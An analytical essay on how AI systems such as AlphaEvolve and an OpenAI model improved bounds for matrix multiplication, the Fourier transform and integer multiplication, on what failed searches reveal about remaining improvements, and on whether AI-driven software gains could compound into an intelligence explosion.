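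They were right about both. On 6 October, the day OpenAI released its proof of 9/4, *A faster matrix multiplication algorithm through structured optimization* (Zadeh, 2026) reported a bound of 2.371159 from the same framework. According to *Semidirect sums of tensors and the matrix multiplication exponent* (Li, 2026), OpenAI's first preprint on ω also refined the laser method, and it too improved the record only slightly.

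This approach could not have reached 9/4. Ambainis, Filmus and Le Gall proved in 2015 that a broad version of the laser method, applied to the Coppersmith–Winograd problem, cannot give a bound below 2.3078. AlphaEvolve could therefore have lowered the bound by at most about 0.064, and any further improvement lay outside the space it was searching.

### The step that experts had missed

The new idea is easiest to follow on a problem that Strassen studied in the 1980s. Take two lists of numbers, x0, x1, …, xq and y0, y1, …, yq, and compute x0·yi + xi·y0 for every i from 1 to q. Done directly, this takes 2q multiplications. Now choose a small number λ and expand one product:

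```
(x0 + λ·xi)(y0 + λ·yi) − x0·y0  =  λ·(x0·yi + xi·y0) + λ²·xi·yi
```

Dividing by λ gives the answer plus an error of λ·xi·yi, which goes to zero with λ. This takes one product for each i plus the shared product x0·y0, or q + 1 in total. For q = 3, that is four multiplications instead of six. Approximate methods of this kind work as well as exact ones for proving bounds on ω.

The problem looks like multiplying a row of two numbers by a 2×3 matrix, where each entry of the answer is also a sum of two products. A method for the format ⟨1,2,3⟩ with four multiplications would give ω ≤ 3·log 4/log 6, or about 2.321. But the two problems differ, because the repeated number comes from the first list in x0·yi and from the second in xi·y0. If we nest the trick to handle larger matrices, the same index labels a row in some of the products and a column in others, so the products do not combine into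 one large matrix multiplication. Strassen invented the laser method to get around this, but it required discarding products, which raised the bound to 2.479.

OpenAI's second preprint contained a way to combine the products after all, which Li calls the *untwisting lemma*. The lemma applies to many problems that share one of their three parts (the two inputs and the output) and are each equivalent to the same matrix multiplication. It merges them into one larger matrix multiplication, with too little extra computation to affect the exponent. Applying it once to Strassen's problem gives ω < 2.322, which is lower than any bound the laser method achieved in the following 40 years.

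Li describes the lemma's proof as an asymmetric use of the laser method itself, and researchers had used asymmetric versions of that method since 1990. Experts already had most of what the proof needed, and they knew about the obstacle because Coppersmith and Winograd had described it in their 1990 paper. This is the best evidence that the old record had stalled for lack of one idea, although a missing step always looks more obvious in hindsight.

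The remaining distance to 9/4 came from a better starting problem, the multiplication of polynomials. Two polynomials with a coefficients each have a product with 2a − 1 coefficients. If we evaluate both at 2a − 1 points and multiply the values, we have enough information to recover the product, so 2a − 1 multiplications replace the usual a². Doğan, Lysikov and colleagues (2026), in *Tensor value and the 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication*, measure how much matrix multiplication this problem contains. Comparing that amount with the cost gives

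a^(4/3) ≤ (2a − 1)^(3/ω)

For this to hold however large a becomes, 4/3 can be at most 3/ω, so ω is at most 9/4.

The same ingredients also settle some rectangular cases. Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam (2026), in *Multiplying matrices via polynomials*, show that multiplying an n×√n matrix by a √n×n one takes about n² operations, the same growth rate as writing down the answer. They also prove that no combination of these ingredients can give a bound on ω below 9/4. By itself this was weak evidence that 9/4 was the minimum, because the laser method also had a barrier, which turned out to be 0.058 above the true value.

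### Why the exponent cannot fall further

Earlier lower bounds, such as Markus Bläser's 2.5n², showed only that matrix multiplication needs at least a constant times n² multiplications, and the constant does not affect the exponent. The November proof, as Maier explains, assumes for contradiction that some algorithm has an exponent below 9/4 by a fixed margin. Such an algorithm could repeatedly compress a kind of network that tests whether all the words in a list are different. This would eventually make the networks smaller than a separate argument shows they can be.

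Other researchers are already using the exact value of ω. *Asymptotic Spectral Geometry and the Complexity of Tensors* (Zhou, 2026) uses it to disprove the natural rule that the complexity of a combined problem is never more than the product of the separate complexities. The counterexample combines two problems of low complexity into one that contains matrix multiplication, and it works because ω is greater than 2.

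### Savings that grew within a week

Results in October beat three other long-standing bounds. The best known algorithms for multiplying two n-bit integers had taken about n log n steps, as had those for the Fourier transform, which converts n samples of a signal into the strengths of its frequencies. The third bound was for 3SUM, the problem of deciding whether any three of n given numbers add up to zero. Theorists had long worked on the assumption that no algorithm could improve on n² steps by a factor of a fixed power of n.

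The first AI-written proofs beat these bounds by tiny factors. Once they were public, other people improved them, and the website Big O Speedrun tracked the results:

| Problem | Old bound | Factor saved by the first AI proof | Factor saved by 12 October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integer multiplication | n log n | (log n)^(1.6 × 10⁻⁵⁵) | (log n)^0.0016 |
| Fourier transform | n log n | (log n)^(10⁻¹³) | (log n)^0.00102 |
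| 3SUM | n² | n^0.0008 | n^0.038 |

In less than a week, the exponent of the saving grew by a factor of about 10⁵² for integer multiplication and ten billion for the Fourier transform. For 3SUM with a million numbers, ignoring constants, the saving went from about 1% to a factor of 1.7. The first versions were probably so weak because any positive saving proves that the old bound was not optimal.

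On 24 November OpenAI settled the question for the Fourier transform, at least in the model theorists normally use, the *linear circuit*. Each step in a linear circuit forms a weighted sum of two values already available. The minimum number of steps needed for the Fourier transform is about n times the square root of log n. The exponent of the saving had gone from 10⁻¹³ to 1/2 in seven weeks, and 1/2 is the largest possible in this model.

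So the size of a first gain was almost useless as a guide to how much improvement was left. Judged by size alone, the Fourier saving of 10⁻¹³ looks like a much stronger sign that little was left than the August gain on ω does. But the Fourier result came from the first version of a new method, while Dupont and colleagues were improving a method that specialists had been tuning for decades.

### Writing proofs instead of raising a score

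AlphaEvolve could work on ω in August because every candidate had a score, unlike an unfinished proof. The October results came from a general model that wrote whole mathematical arguments. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that the model mostly received a single prompt for each problem.

Such arguments can be cheap to find. OpenAI put the token cost of an earlier set of results on ten open problems at roughly $2,000, according to *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. People then used the same model to turn the arguments into manuscripts.

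Xie (2026), in *What the Machine Invented*, finds that proofs in the October release repeatedly show that something exists without constructing it. The proof of the 9/4 exponent, for example, bounds the number of operations needed for matrix multiplication without giving an algorithm, so an evaluator that runs programs would have had nothing to run. Rafael Pass soon gave a constructive proof, as did Shpilka (2026) in *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*.

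Writing proofs may not explain all of the difference between August and October. OpenAI's model may also have been much stronger than the ones AlphaEvolve used, and OpenAI may have spent far more on computing. The closest thing to a controlled comparison is OpenAI's first preprint on ω, which stayed within the laser method and gained very little. This suggests that leaving the old method mattered more than a better model or more computing power, though one case isn't enough to establish that.

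### What Lean has checked

OpenAI's Lean proof covers the statement that the exponent ω is exactly 9/4 over every field, along with matching results for rectangular matrices. It applies to programs that add, subtract and multiply. OpenAI's manuscript also allows division and gives a minimum for each matrix size, and the Lean proof covers neither. Division matters little for the exponent, since Strassen showed in 1973 that it can be removed over infinite fields without changing ω. Doğan and colleagues wrote a separate Lean proof of the upper bound. Others have also used OpenAI's Lean library, and *Three-Block Bounds for the Asymptotic Rank of Weighted Graph Tensors* (2026) relies on its results for rectangular matrices to prove new lower bounds for related problems.

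For the Fourier transform, Lean has checked both the upper and the lower bound. Maier (2026), in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims*, describes how a blogger called Ikesan rebuilt the proof in about four hours on an Apple computer. As a test, Ikesan changed the exponent in the statement from 1/2 to 1/3, and the checker rejected the altered version.

Big O Speedrun also lists the 3SUM bound of n^1.962 as verified in Lean. For integer multiplication, it lists a saving of (log n)^0.0015 as verified by people, and a slightly larger saving of (log n)^0.0016 as claimed.

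### Galactic algorithms

The main objection to these results is that they are useless in practice. An algorithm that is faster only on inputs too large ever to occur is called a *galactic algorithm*. *Galactus the Devourer* (Recht 2026) gives an extreme example from another OpenAI result, an algorithm for the satisfiability problem, which asks whether some assignment of true and false to a formula's variables makes the formula true. Trying every assignment takes exponential time, and the new algorithm is faster in theory. But it still tries every assignment unless the formula has at least 10^(10²⁵) variables, and the universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms.

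In *What AI math is like*, Vitalik Buterin (2026) thinks that most, but not all, recent AI-discovered algorithms are galactic, and he explains how the new multiplication algorithm saves work. Fast multiplication splits each number into digits, applies a Fourier transform to both lists, multiplies them position by position, transforms back and carries. The new algorithm arranges the values in a grid with one direction for each of several prime numbers, which breaks a long transform into short ones. Many steps in these short transforms combine just two values, and the algorithm performs such steps along many directions at once. Each group of these steps amounts to a *Walsh transform*, which applies simple two-value steps along every direction of a grid. OpenAI's model found a way to compute a large batch of Walsh transforms with slightly less work than computing each separately. The saving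 requires many directions and a huge batch, so it appears only for enormous numbers.

Even without that overhead, the saving would be small. For numbers with a billion bits, log n is about 30, and 30 to the power 0.0016 is about 1.0055, so the improved algorithm would save roughly 0.5%, ignoring constant factors. With the original exponent, the saving would be less than one part in 10⁵⁴, which is far less than one of the roughly 30 billion steps the old algorithm takes at this size.

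The Fourier result has a larger possible benefit. Going from n log n steps to n times the square root of log n would make the computation at most four to five times faster for a million samples, by Maier's estimate, ignoring constant factors. But the model leaves out the time needed to move data, which dominates in real programs, and it allows weights of any size. Jacques Morgenstern proved in 1973 that n log n steps are necessary when no weight is larger than 1. The faster circuits must therefore use larger weights, which can amplify rounding errors.

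For matrices, too, the exact exponent reveals very little about practical sizes. For 4,096×4,096 matrices, the manuscript's minimum of n^(9/4)/2 is about 67 million multiplications. The 48-multiplication scheme, applied recursively, uses 12.2 billion, about 180 times as many. Nobody knows how much of that difference a better scheme could remove.

The objection is correct about practical value, but it applies to both the August and October results. The laser method is far too slow at realistic sizes, so Dupont and colleagues' improvement saves no computing time either. The comparison between the two results is about growth rates, which do differ.

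### What experts had believed

The mathematician David Harvey helped develop the n log n algorithm that the new multiplication method builds on. In *On the recently proposed o(n log n) integer multiplication algorithm* (Harvey, 2026), he writes that experts widely believed n log n to be optimal. Unlike this result, he adds, many of OpenAI's other surprising results "were at least supposed to be true".

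Harvey considers the improvement enormous, even with the original exponent of 2⁻¹⁸². In 1971 Schönhage and Strassen reached n log n log log n, and the next 50 years of work removed only the log log n factor. Any fixed power of log n, however small, eventually grows larger than log log n, so by this standard the new result is a far bigger improvement than those 50 years produced. After two weeks of study, mostly spent asking Claude Fable 5.1 to explain the paper, Harvey found the result plausible but had understood only a small part of the proof.

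With matrix multiplication, many experts made the opposite mistake and expected more room for improvement than there was. Quanta Magazine's *Matrix Multiplication Inches Closer to Mythic Goal* (2021) reported that opinions about whether the exponent, ω, was 2 came down to "a sense of how the world should be". In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) recalls colleagues who were extremely confident that it was. Aaronson doubted it because nobody had a strong argument either way. If his colleagues had been right, the 2025 record would have been 0.371 above the minimum, about three times its actual distance.

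Aaronson was more surprised that AI could prove any lower bound above 2, because he had expected this to be nearly as hard as proving P ≠ NP, the most famous open question in the field. The matching lower bound for the Fourier transform was similarly surprising. Without these lower bounds, 9/4 and n times the square root of log n would only be the latest records, and experts would still be guessing how much improvement was left.

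## When does a search that finds little show that little is left?

Matching lower bounds like those for ω and the Fourier transform are rare. For most records, the only evidence about how much is left is that someone looked for an improvement and found none or a very small one. How much a failed search shows depends on its *detection power*, the chance that it finds an improvement if one exists.

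Imagine 100 records, 50 of which are not yet optimal. A search with a detection power of 0.9 beats 45 of those 50 and fails on the other 55 records. Only five of the 55 still have room for improvement, or 9%. A search with a detection power of 0.2 beats ten records and fails on 90, and 40 of the 90 still have room, or 44%. In general, if an improvement exists with probability p and the search has detection power d, the probability after a failure is

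p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)

People can reasonably disagree about p. One of the few published estimates concerns FrontierMath: Open Problems, a set of 50 problems whose solutions are objects that a program can check. Adamczewski and Bloom report in *FrontierMath Erdős* that the set's makers think 10–40% of the problems have no solution of the required kind, which puts p between 0.6 and 0.9. If a search with d = 0.2 fails, there is still a 55–88% chance that a solution exists. If d = 0.9, the chance is 13–47%. Even a powerful search that fails can't rule out an improvement if there was good reason to expect one, but the estimate of d usually affects the result more than the estimate of p.

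### What raises or lowers detection power

A search can find only answers that its representation can express. If the better answer needs fractions and the search uses only whole numbers, its detection power d, the chance that it finds an improvement if one exists, is zero however long it runs. Usually nobody knows whether the better answer is out of reach. If there is a 30% chance that it is, d can't exceed 0.7. Then, if the chance that an improvement exists was 50% before the search, finding nothing can't lower it below 23%, even with unlimited running time.

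Repeating a failed search helps show that little is left only if the search is able to find what remains. Four of FunSearch's 140 runs found the cap set of size 512, so each run had about a 3% chance of finding it. At that rate, ten failed runs would lower the chance that a better answer exists from 50% to 43%, and 100 failed runs would lower it to 5%. But the researchers could estimate the rate only because some runs succeeded. When every run fails, the results don't show whether there is no better answer or the search cannot reach it.

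A search's power to detect an improvement also depends on its evaluator. The evaluator has to give useful credit for partial progress, which is harder than it sounds. A score that counted nonzero cells, for instance, would have steered AlphaTensor away from Strassen's scheme. It also has to recognise a correct answer. In July 2026, FrontierMath: Open Problems removed two problems because the checking programs "would not detect correct solutions with high enough fidelity".

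How much a search finds depends on the amount of searching, in ways that are hard to predict. Oved and colleagues ran each of their three evolutionary systems 40 times on a version of the Heilbronn triangle problem. EvoX's best run scored 19% higher than its average run, so someone who ran it once would typically have fallen well short of the best score. Running a search for longer does not reliably make up for running it fewer times. On PRISM, a task about distributing language models across processors, EvoX did not improve after 60 rounds.

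PRISM also shows how easily a score can be mistaken for the maximum. The best of EvoX's 40 runs and the best of OpenEvolve's 40 both scored 26.256, and most people would have concluded that no higher score was possible. But AdaEvolve reached 26.788, so both systems missed a better solution unless AdaEvolve's score exploits a flaw in the evaluator. Few of AdaEvolve's own runs can have scored that high, since their average was only 26.285.

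When two search methods both find nothing, that is much stronger evidence that little is left if they fail for unrelated reasons. Suppose there is a 50% chance that an improvement exists, and each method would find it 70% of the time. One failed search lowers that chance to 23%. If the methods fail independently, both miss an existing improvement only 9% of the time, and a second failure lowers the chance to 8%. If they always fail on the same problems, the second search adds no information and the chance stays at 23%. Systems that share a language model, an evaluator or a formulation of the problem are probably closer to the second case.

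### Ways to measure it

The most direct way to check whether a search would find remaining improvements is to run it on a problem with a known answer. AlphaEvolve stopped at 1.5080 on the Hardy–Littlewood constant, whose true value is about 1.5675, which shows that a search can stop while improvement is still possible. But these tests can also overstate how well a search would find improvements on open problems, because the language model may have read the solution to a solved one.

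Another check is to run a different search on the same list. Perminov improved 79 of 680 matrix formats in March 2026 and 207 of the same 680 in June. All 207 must already have had room for improvement in March, so the March search found improvements for at most 38% of the formats where one existed. At least 128 of the 601 formats it failed to improve could still be improved, so its failures did not reliably show that a format was exhausted.

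Yes-or-no questions offer a third check. Each should have a proof or a disproof, unless it can't be settled from the axioms used, so a failed search doesn't mean there was nothing to find. Adamczewski and Bloom gave five AI models 68 open problems posed or popularised by Paul Erdős, with a budget of $300 per problem. To succeed, a model had to prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 3% of the problems and the other four models on none.

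The strongest model's detection power was therefore about 3% on this set at this price. If the chance that there was something to find was 50% before the search, a failure would lower it only to 49%. The 3% figure does not carry over to easier problems, because Bloom picked these from 652 open ones for their interest and difficulty. It may also understate the models' mathematical ability, since a model got no credit for a correct argument it couldn't write in Lean.

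### Two records that stood still

Over F2, no method found a way to multiply 3×3 matrices with fewer than 23 multiplications, and 23 turned out to be the minimum. The record for ω, the exponent of matrix multiplication, also barely moved for 36 years, but it was still 0.121 above the true value.

The difference between the two cases was already visible in 2025. The searches for 3×3 schemes used methods with little in common, and over F2 their limits on the weights excluded no schemes. Some of these programs had also broken records for slightly larger formats, which showed that they could find improvements when there were any.

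The records for ω since 1990 had all come from refining the laser method on one starting problem, which is closer to one long search than to many independent ones. Specialists had also known since 2015 that this approach could not get below 2.3078, so its failure to find a lower value was no evidence that none existed. They could not have inferred from this that the answer was 2.25, but they could have inferred that the stability of the record was very weak evidence about where the answer lay.

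The same checks justify less confidence that little is left to find for multiplying 3×3 matrices over the rationals. Most of the searches could not produce algorithms with fractional coefficients, so their failure to find one that uses 22 multiplications is weaker evidence that none exists.

### What a small success adds

An improvement of any size proves that the old record was not optimal. Its size is much weaker evidence about the next improvement, especially when the record is a whole number. A new record for the kissing number in 11 dimensions must add at least one sphere, and a better matrix multiplication scheme must save at least one multiplication. The smallest possible gain was therefore 2.0% for 4×4 matrices, 3.0% for ⟨2,4,5⟩ and 1.0% for ⟨4,4,8⟩. Half of AlphaEvolve's 14 improvements were the smallest possible, so their percentages depend entirely on how large the old records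 were.

A gain of one unit doesn't by itself show that only one was left, because the search may have got stuck before finding more. In 2022, the record for multiplying 5×5 matrices with a scheme that works over any field fell by one multiplication, from 98 to 97. The next improvement, in 2025, saved four more.

A success makes later failures by the same search more informative, because it shows that the search works on the problem. Suppose it is equally likely that a search cannot reach any improvement and that it has an 80% chance of finding one if one exists. If we start with a 50% chance that an improvement exists, a failure lowers that chance to 38%. If the search has already found one improvement, we can rule out the first possibility, and a failure to find another lowers the chance that another exists from 50% to 17%.

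That calculation assumes that the second improvement would be as easy to reach as the first, which is often doubtful. AlphaEvolve found a scheme with 48 multiplications for 4×4 matrices but not one with 47, which is some evidence against a scheme with 47. But it could not have found a scheme that needs thirds in every coordinate system.

### Why hit rates are hard to compare

AlphaEvolve improved on the best known result for about 20% of some 50 mathematical problems. This rate is the share of records that can be beaten multiplied by AlphaEvolve's chance of beating one that can be, so by itself it doesn't show how many of the other records can still be beaten. If only 20% of the records could be beaten and AlphaEvolve always succeeded on those, none of the others can be improved. The rate would be the same if every record could be beaten and AlphaEvolve succeeded a fifth of the time, but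 then all the others can still be improved.

AlphaEvolve matched the record on 75% of problems, which *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) treats as a sign that the method is reliable. The matches are some evidence of that, since a weak search would not have produced so many. But a language model can match a record by recalling a published construction, and recall doesn't help it find a better one.

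OpenAI's October release reported progress on 372 problems. The company had given its model about 4,000, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), so the rate was about 9%. These are the rates for the problem sets with a known denominator:

| Problem set | Tried | Successes | Rate | What counts as a success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
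| AlphaEvolve's problems | about 50 | about 10 | 20% | any improvement on the best known value |
| OpenAI's October release | about 4,000 | 372 | 9% | a solution or partial progress |
| Perminov's formats, March 2026 | 680 | 79 | 12% | a better scheme |
| Perminov's formats, June 2026 | 680 | 207 | 30% | a better scheme |
| Erdős statements from a public library | 353 | 9 | 2.5% | a proof or disproof in Lean |
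| FrontierMath Erdős, GPT-6 Astra | 68 | 2 | 3% | a proof or disproof in Lean |

Success meant different things for AlphaEvolve and OpenAI's model, so the results don't show that AlphaEvolve was twice as good or that its problems had twice as much room for improvement. AlphaEvolve succeeds when it improves a number, even in the sixth decimal place. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counts 63% of the 372 problems in OpenAI's release as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. Those full solutions make up about 6% of the problems tried.

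The kinds of problem differ too. Georgiev and colleagues explain that AlphaEvolve was designed mainly to construct objects with good numerical properties. Leech and colleagues classify only 21% of OpenAI's results as counterexamples, and most of the rest are proofs of general statements. When AlphaEvolve fails to beat a record, the record may already be optimal. But a well-posed yes-or-no question normally has an answer, so in most of OpenAI's failures there was probably an answer that the search didn't find.

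The effort per problem also differed greatly. People designed AlphaEvolve's scores, gave it hints and reran it when it fell short. OpenAI's model mostly received one prompt per problem. The company's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says a result took, on average, computing equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate the cost of that at $100–$1,000.

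Even counting the successes takes judgement. The nine Erdős statements in the table come from seven problems, and Adamczewski and Bloom consider only four of the seven unambiguously resolved.

### The failures nobody reports

Many announcements don't include the number of problems attempted. Adamczewski and Bloom quote a complaint from Terence Tao's lecture at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians: "Successes are announced and failures are not." In Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), Tao describes the results as "scattered successes among a big sea of unreported failures".

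In August 2026, for example, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented "a selection of ten results" on problems where there had been no progress on the main result for at least a decade. The company said each cost under $2,000, but Willison (2026) pointed out that it didn't say how many other problems it had spent that much on without solving them. *OpenAI, updated*, a post on the mathematics blog Persiflage (2026), repeated a rumour that the team had tried about 500 problems, though the blogger wasn't sure how well informed the source was. If the rumour is right and the failures cost about as much as the successes, each solution cost closer to $100,000. A reader replied that OpenAI was also said to have many unreleased results, in which case this estimate counts too few successes.

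A thorough search that fails to beat a record is the best evidence, short of a proof, that the record is near its limit. If researchers publish only their successes, that evidence never appears, and the literature makes it look as though every search beats the record. Georgiev and colleagues are an exception, since they describe many attempts that only matched the record or fell short of it.

The choice of problems also biases the evidence. AI search needs a score, so its results come from problems where a program can check a candidate quickly. Adamczewski and Bloom note that the vast majority of open problems require a general proof instead. Quick checking probably also led researchers to run conventional computer searches on many of the problems that AI search later took up, so the remaining gains there could be unusually small.

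### The case for each reading

The best argument that little is left is that AI's successes seem to cluster where few people have looked, so records that many people have worked on should be much harder to beat. Tao told Quanta Magazine that current models are "very good at scouring big lists of problems for low-hanging fruit". Bloom, who runs the website that collects Erdős's problems, says that many of the ones AI solved were obscure, and that the solutions were straightforward modifications of well-known techniques. Similarly, in the results on small matrices, improvements were common among hundreds of rarely studied formats and scarce among the smallest ones, several of which now have proofs that the old record was optimal.

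But Bloom also lists exceptions. AI solved the unit distance conjecture and two other Erdős problems that were famous in their fields and that many papers had studied. According to Leech and colleagues, the October release includes apparent proofs for 90 of the 500 open problems ranked as most important. That is at least 18% of those the model tried, about twice the rate for the whole set. AI models produced the ranking, but these figures don't support the idea that attention alone leaves little to find in a problem.

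Harvey's account of integer multiplication contains the best argument that shrinking gains don't show that little is left. Gains shrank after 1971. Fürer's improvement in 2007 was small, later ones were much smaller, and the record appeared to be settling at n log n. Then the 2026 algorithm went below n log n, an improvement Harvey calls exponentially larger than any of those steps. The shrinking gains had correctly indicated the limit of one approach, but experts had mistaken it for the limit of the problem.

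Aaronson (2026) adds in *The Mathocalypse* that new ideas make further results possible, and expects that mathematicians who understood the ideas in the October papers could do "all sorts of new things" with them, some of practical value. Some of the new results in the release have already led to another. One paper proves that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in fractions, and Leech and colleagues note that the proof depends on two other new results from the same release. A search that failed on that problem a few months earlier would have lacked both results, so its failure would have shown very little about whether the problem was solvable.

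The weakness of this argument is that it relies on the bounds that fell. About 3,600 of OpenAI's problems saw no reported progress, and for some of them the improvement sought may not exist. Large gains can also quickly leave little left to improve. By late November, Aaronson was describing old questions as getting "straight-up *answered*". The exponent ω had fallen by 0.12 in October, and seven weeks later nobody could lower it any further.

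## What do the gains imply for AI that improves AI software?

AlphaEvolve runs on Google's Gemini models, and Google has used it to speed up the software that trains them. If AI systems can keep making AI software more efficient, each improvement frees computing power that could help find the next one. How far this process can go depends on how much more efficient AI software can become and how quickly further improvements become harder to find.

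### AlphaEvolve in Google's own systems

By May 2025 AlphaEvolve had worked on four parts of Google's computing systems, which Novikov and colleagues describe along with the versions it had to beat:

| Part | Earlier version | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Data-centre scheduling | rule already in use | 0.7% of all computing resources recovered |
| Matrix multiplication in Gemini's training | rule designed by experts | 23% faster, and 1% off total training time |
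| Attention code for running a large model | code that a compiler had already optimised | 32% faster, and 15% for the surrounding code |
| Arithmetic circuit in a TPU chip | circuit that engineers had already optimised | unnecessary bits removed |

The scheduling problem resembles bin packing, except that each item has two sizes. A job needs both processor capacity and memory, and a machine that runs out of one can't use what it has left of the other. AlphaEvolve wrote a rule that scores the machines that could take a job. If the job would use a share c of a machine's free processor capacity and a share m of its free memory, the score is

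−(c + m + c/m + m/c)

and the highest score wins. The last two terms add up to the least when c and m are equal, so the rule prefers machines on which the job uses up both resources at the same rate. Suppose a job needs 4 processor cores and 8 gigabytes of memory. A machine with 8 cores and 16 gigabytes free scores −3, because both shares are one half. A machine with 16 cores and 10 gigabytes free scores about −4.6. The job goes to the first machine. On the second, it would have left 12 cores with only 2 gigabytes between them.

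Google developed the rule in a simulator and then measured the 0.7% across its real data centres. Novikov and colleagues don't report how much capacity is still stranded, so we can't calculate what share of the stranded capacity the rule recovered. That share would be about a third if 2% of the fleet had been stranded before, but only about 3.5% if 20% had been.

The matrix result concerns a *kernel*, a small program that carries out one heavy operation on a chip. This kernel cuts a large matrix multiplication into tiles, and AlphaEvolve rewrote the rule that chooses the tile sizes. The number of multiplications stays the same, but the chip spends less time waiting for data. Novikov and colleagues ran the search on half of the matrix shapes that Google's engineers used and tested the rule on the other half, so the 23% gain doesn't come only from fitting the rule to the shapes used in the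 search. The work took days, compared with months for engineers.

Running 23% faster cut the kernel's running time to 1/1.23 of what it had been, a saving of about 19%. If that reduced Gemini's total training time by 1%, the kernel had accounted for about 5% of the total. (The 1% is rounded, so the true share could be anywhere from about 3% to 8%.) Even reducing the kernel's running time to zero would therefore have saved only about 5%.

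AlphaEvolve edited the low-level instructions that a compiler had produced for attention, the operation that lets a language model relate each part of a text to the others. It did this for one configuration of one model. The circuit change mattered least of the four, because other design tools later in the process independently found the same saving.

### Are the gains larger where experts had looked less?

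The attention result fits this idea. Its gain was the largest, and Novikov and colleagues explain that engineers don't typically edit such low-level instructions by hand. The circuit fits too, since it had already been studied closely and AlphaEvolve found nothing in it that existing tools would have missed. The tiling rule fits less well, because experts had also designed it, yet AlphaEvolve still made that kernel 23% faster. The 0.7% can't be compared directly with the other percentages, which describe single programs, because it is a share of everything Google's data centres do.

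Later results are also mixed. In May 2026 Novikov and colleagues reported that AlphaEvolve had cut by 20% the extra writing that Google's Spanner database does each time it stores data. It had also suggested compiler changes that make software take up nearly 9% less storage, and in two days it had found better rules for deciding what to keep in fast memory, a job that had taken people months. Google now uses it regularly in designing TPUs.

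Some outside companies gained much more. The payments company Klarna doubled the training speed of one of its largest models, and the chemistry software company Schrödinger made its models of the forces between atoms about four times as fast, both to train and to run. FM Logistic improved its warehouse routing by 10.4% over solutions it had already optimised heavily. According to Google Cloud, the routing program now runs in production in Poland. Among other methods, it puts badly fitting orders back in the pool for a later route to collect.

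Klarna and Schrödinger probably have fewer people tuning AI code than Google does, which would explain the difference. But the announcement doesn't describe the code they started from, so the factor of four could reflect a brilliant idea, slow original code, or some of both. The companies also chose which results to publish, so we can't tell how common such savings are. Still, Google's own cases show that AI search could find improvements worth deploying even in software that a company with many specialists used every day.

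### The returns parameter

Forecasters summarise how quickly research gets harder with a *returns parameter*, r, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research effort to date doubles. The parameter is part of the Jones model, which relates research effort to results, as *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* explains.

Suppose AI systems do all the research and the number of chips is fixed. Whenever AI software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. But the next doubling of efficiency also takes more work than the last one:

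| r | Work for the next doubling, compared with the last | Researchers available | Time for the next doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 times as much | 2 times as many | 2 times as long |
| 1 | 2 times as much | 2 times as many | the same |
| 2 | 1.4 times as much | 2 times as many | 0.7 times as long |

When r is 0.5, for example, one doubling of efficiency requires two doublings of cumulative effort, so each doubling of efficiency takes four times as much work as the one before. Progress speeds up if r is above 1, because the supply of researchers grows faster than the difficulty, and slows down if r is below 1, even though AI does all the work.

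No program can become more efficient than the best possible one, so r must eventually fall. Two hypothetical programs would each have an r of 1.5 if their room for improvement were unlimited. For each, r shrinks in proportion to the share of the best possible efficiency that the program has already reached.

The first program is at 80% of the best possible efficiency. Only a fifth of the original returns are left, so r is 0.3. Its efficiency can improve by at most another 25%, so further research can't double it.

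The second program is at 0.1% of its ceiling, so r is still very close to 1.5. The program's efficiency can grow more than 300-fold before r falls to 1. If the first doubling takes a year, the eighth takes a little over three months. The ninth takes about four months because the ceiling has begun to slow progress, and a tenth would exceed the ceiling.

### Do mature problems resemble AI software?

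Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth of Forethought, a research organisation, argued in 2025 that AI software could behave like the second program. They call the result a *software intelligence explosion*, in which AI systems improve AI software faster and faster without additional chips. They thought the available evidence made it plausible that r is above 1. They also tentatively concluded that neither the fixed supply of computing power for experiments nor the time it takes to train each new model would prevent an explosion.

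Many problems in small matrix multiplication and sorting are at or near their limits, but this doesn't imply that AI software is too. A matrix multiplication scheme has to produce exactly the product AB, so a proof can set a minimum number of multiplications. A trained model doesn't need particular weights, so researchers can change the network, the training data or the training procedure as long as the finished model performs well. Even if a proof shows that one computation can't be done in fewer operations, they can replace it with a different one.

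There is also some reason to think AI software can still improve a great deal. People learn a language from much less text than today's models need, so much more efficient learning is possible, at least in people. This is only suggestive, because a method that needs less text could still need as much computing.

Mature problems are a better guide to the parts of AI software than to the whole. Training consists largely of matrix multiplications, and specialists have tuned the kernels for years. The new exponent of 9/4 doesn't help there, because the algorithms behind it are faster only for matrices far too large to occur in practice. The AlphaTensor schemes that were timed saved around a tenth of the running time on older chips. If AI could improve only parts whose output must stay the same, the returns would probably fall quickly. The case for an explosion therefore depends on AI finding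 better ways to train models, as well as faster ways to carry out the existing steps.

Direct measurements of r for AI software have not settled whether it is above 1. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* reports estimates by Epoch AI for computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and language models, which fall on both sides of 1 and are very uncertain. One reason for the uncertainty is that r depends on how fast research effort grew, which is hard to measure. Suppose efficiency doubled one and a half times a year. Then r was 1.5 if cumulative effort doubled each year, but 0.75 if it quadrupled, and an r of 0.75 would mean that an explosion fizzles out.

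The model itself may not apply either. Economists developed it for whole economies, where research effort grows by a few per cent a year. In a software intelligence explosion, effort would grow by orders of magnitude within a few years, and nobody has observed how such rapid growth affects research progress.

Another objection is that better data may account for most past efficiency gains, as Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests. Much of the rest may come from scaling up, through a few changes that help more as training runs get larger, rather than from a steady stream of new algorithms. This matters because an explosion is supposed to happen on a fixed number of chips. If half of the past doublings depended on larger training runs, an estimate of 1.5 for r would drop to 0.75. Epoch AI also thinks some analyses of a possible explosion used overly conservative estimates,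 so the correction could go in either direction.

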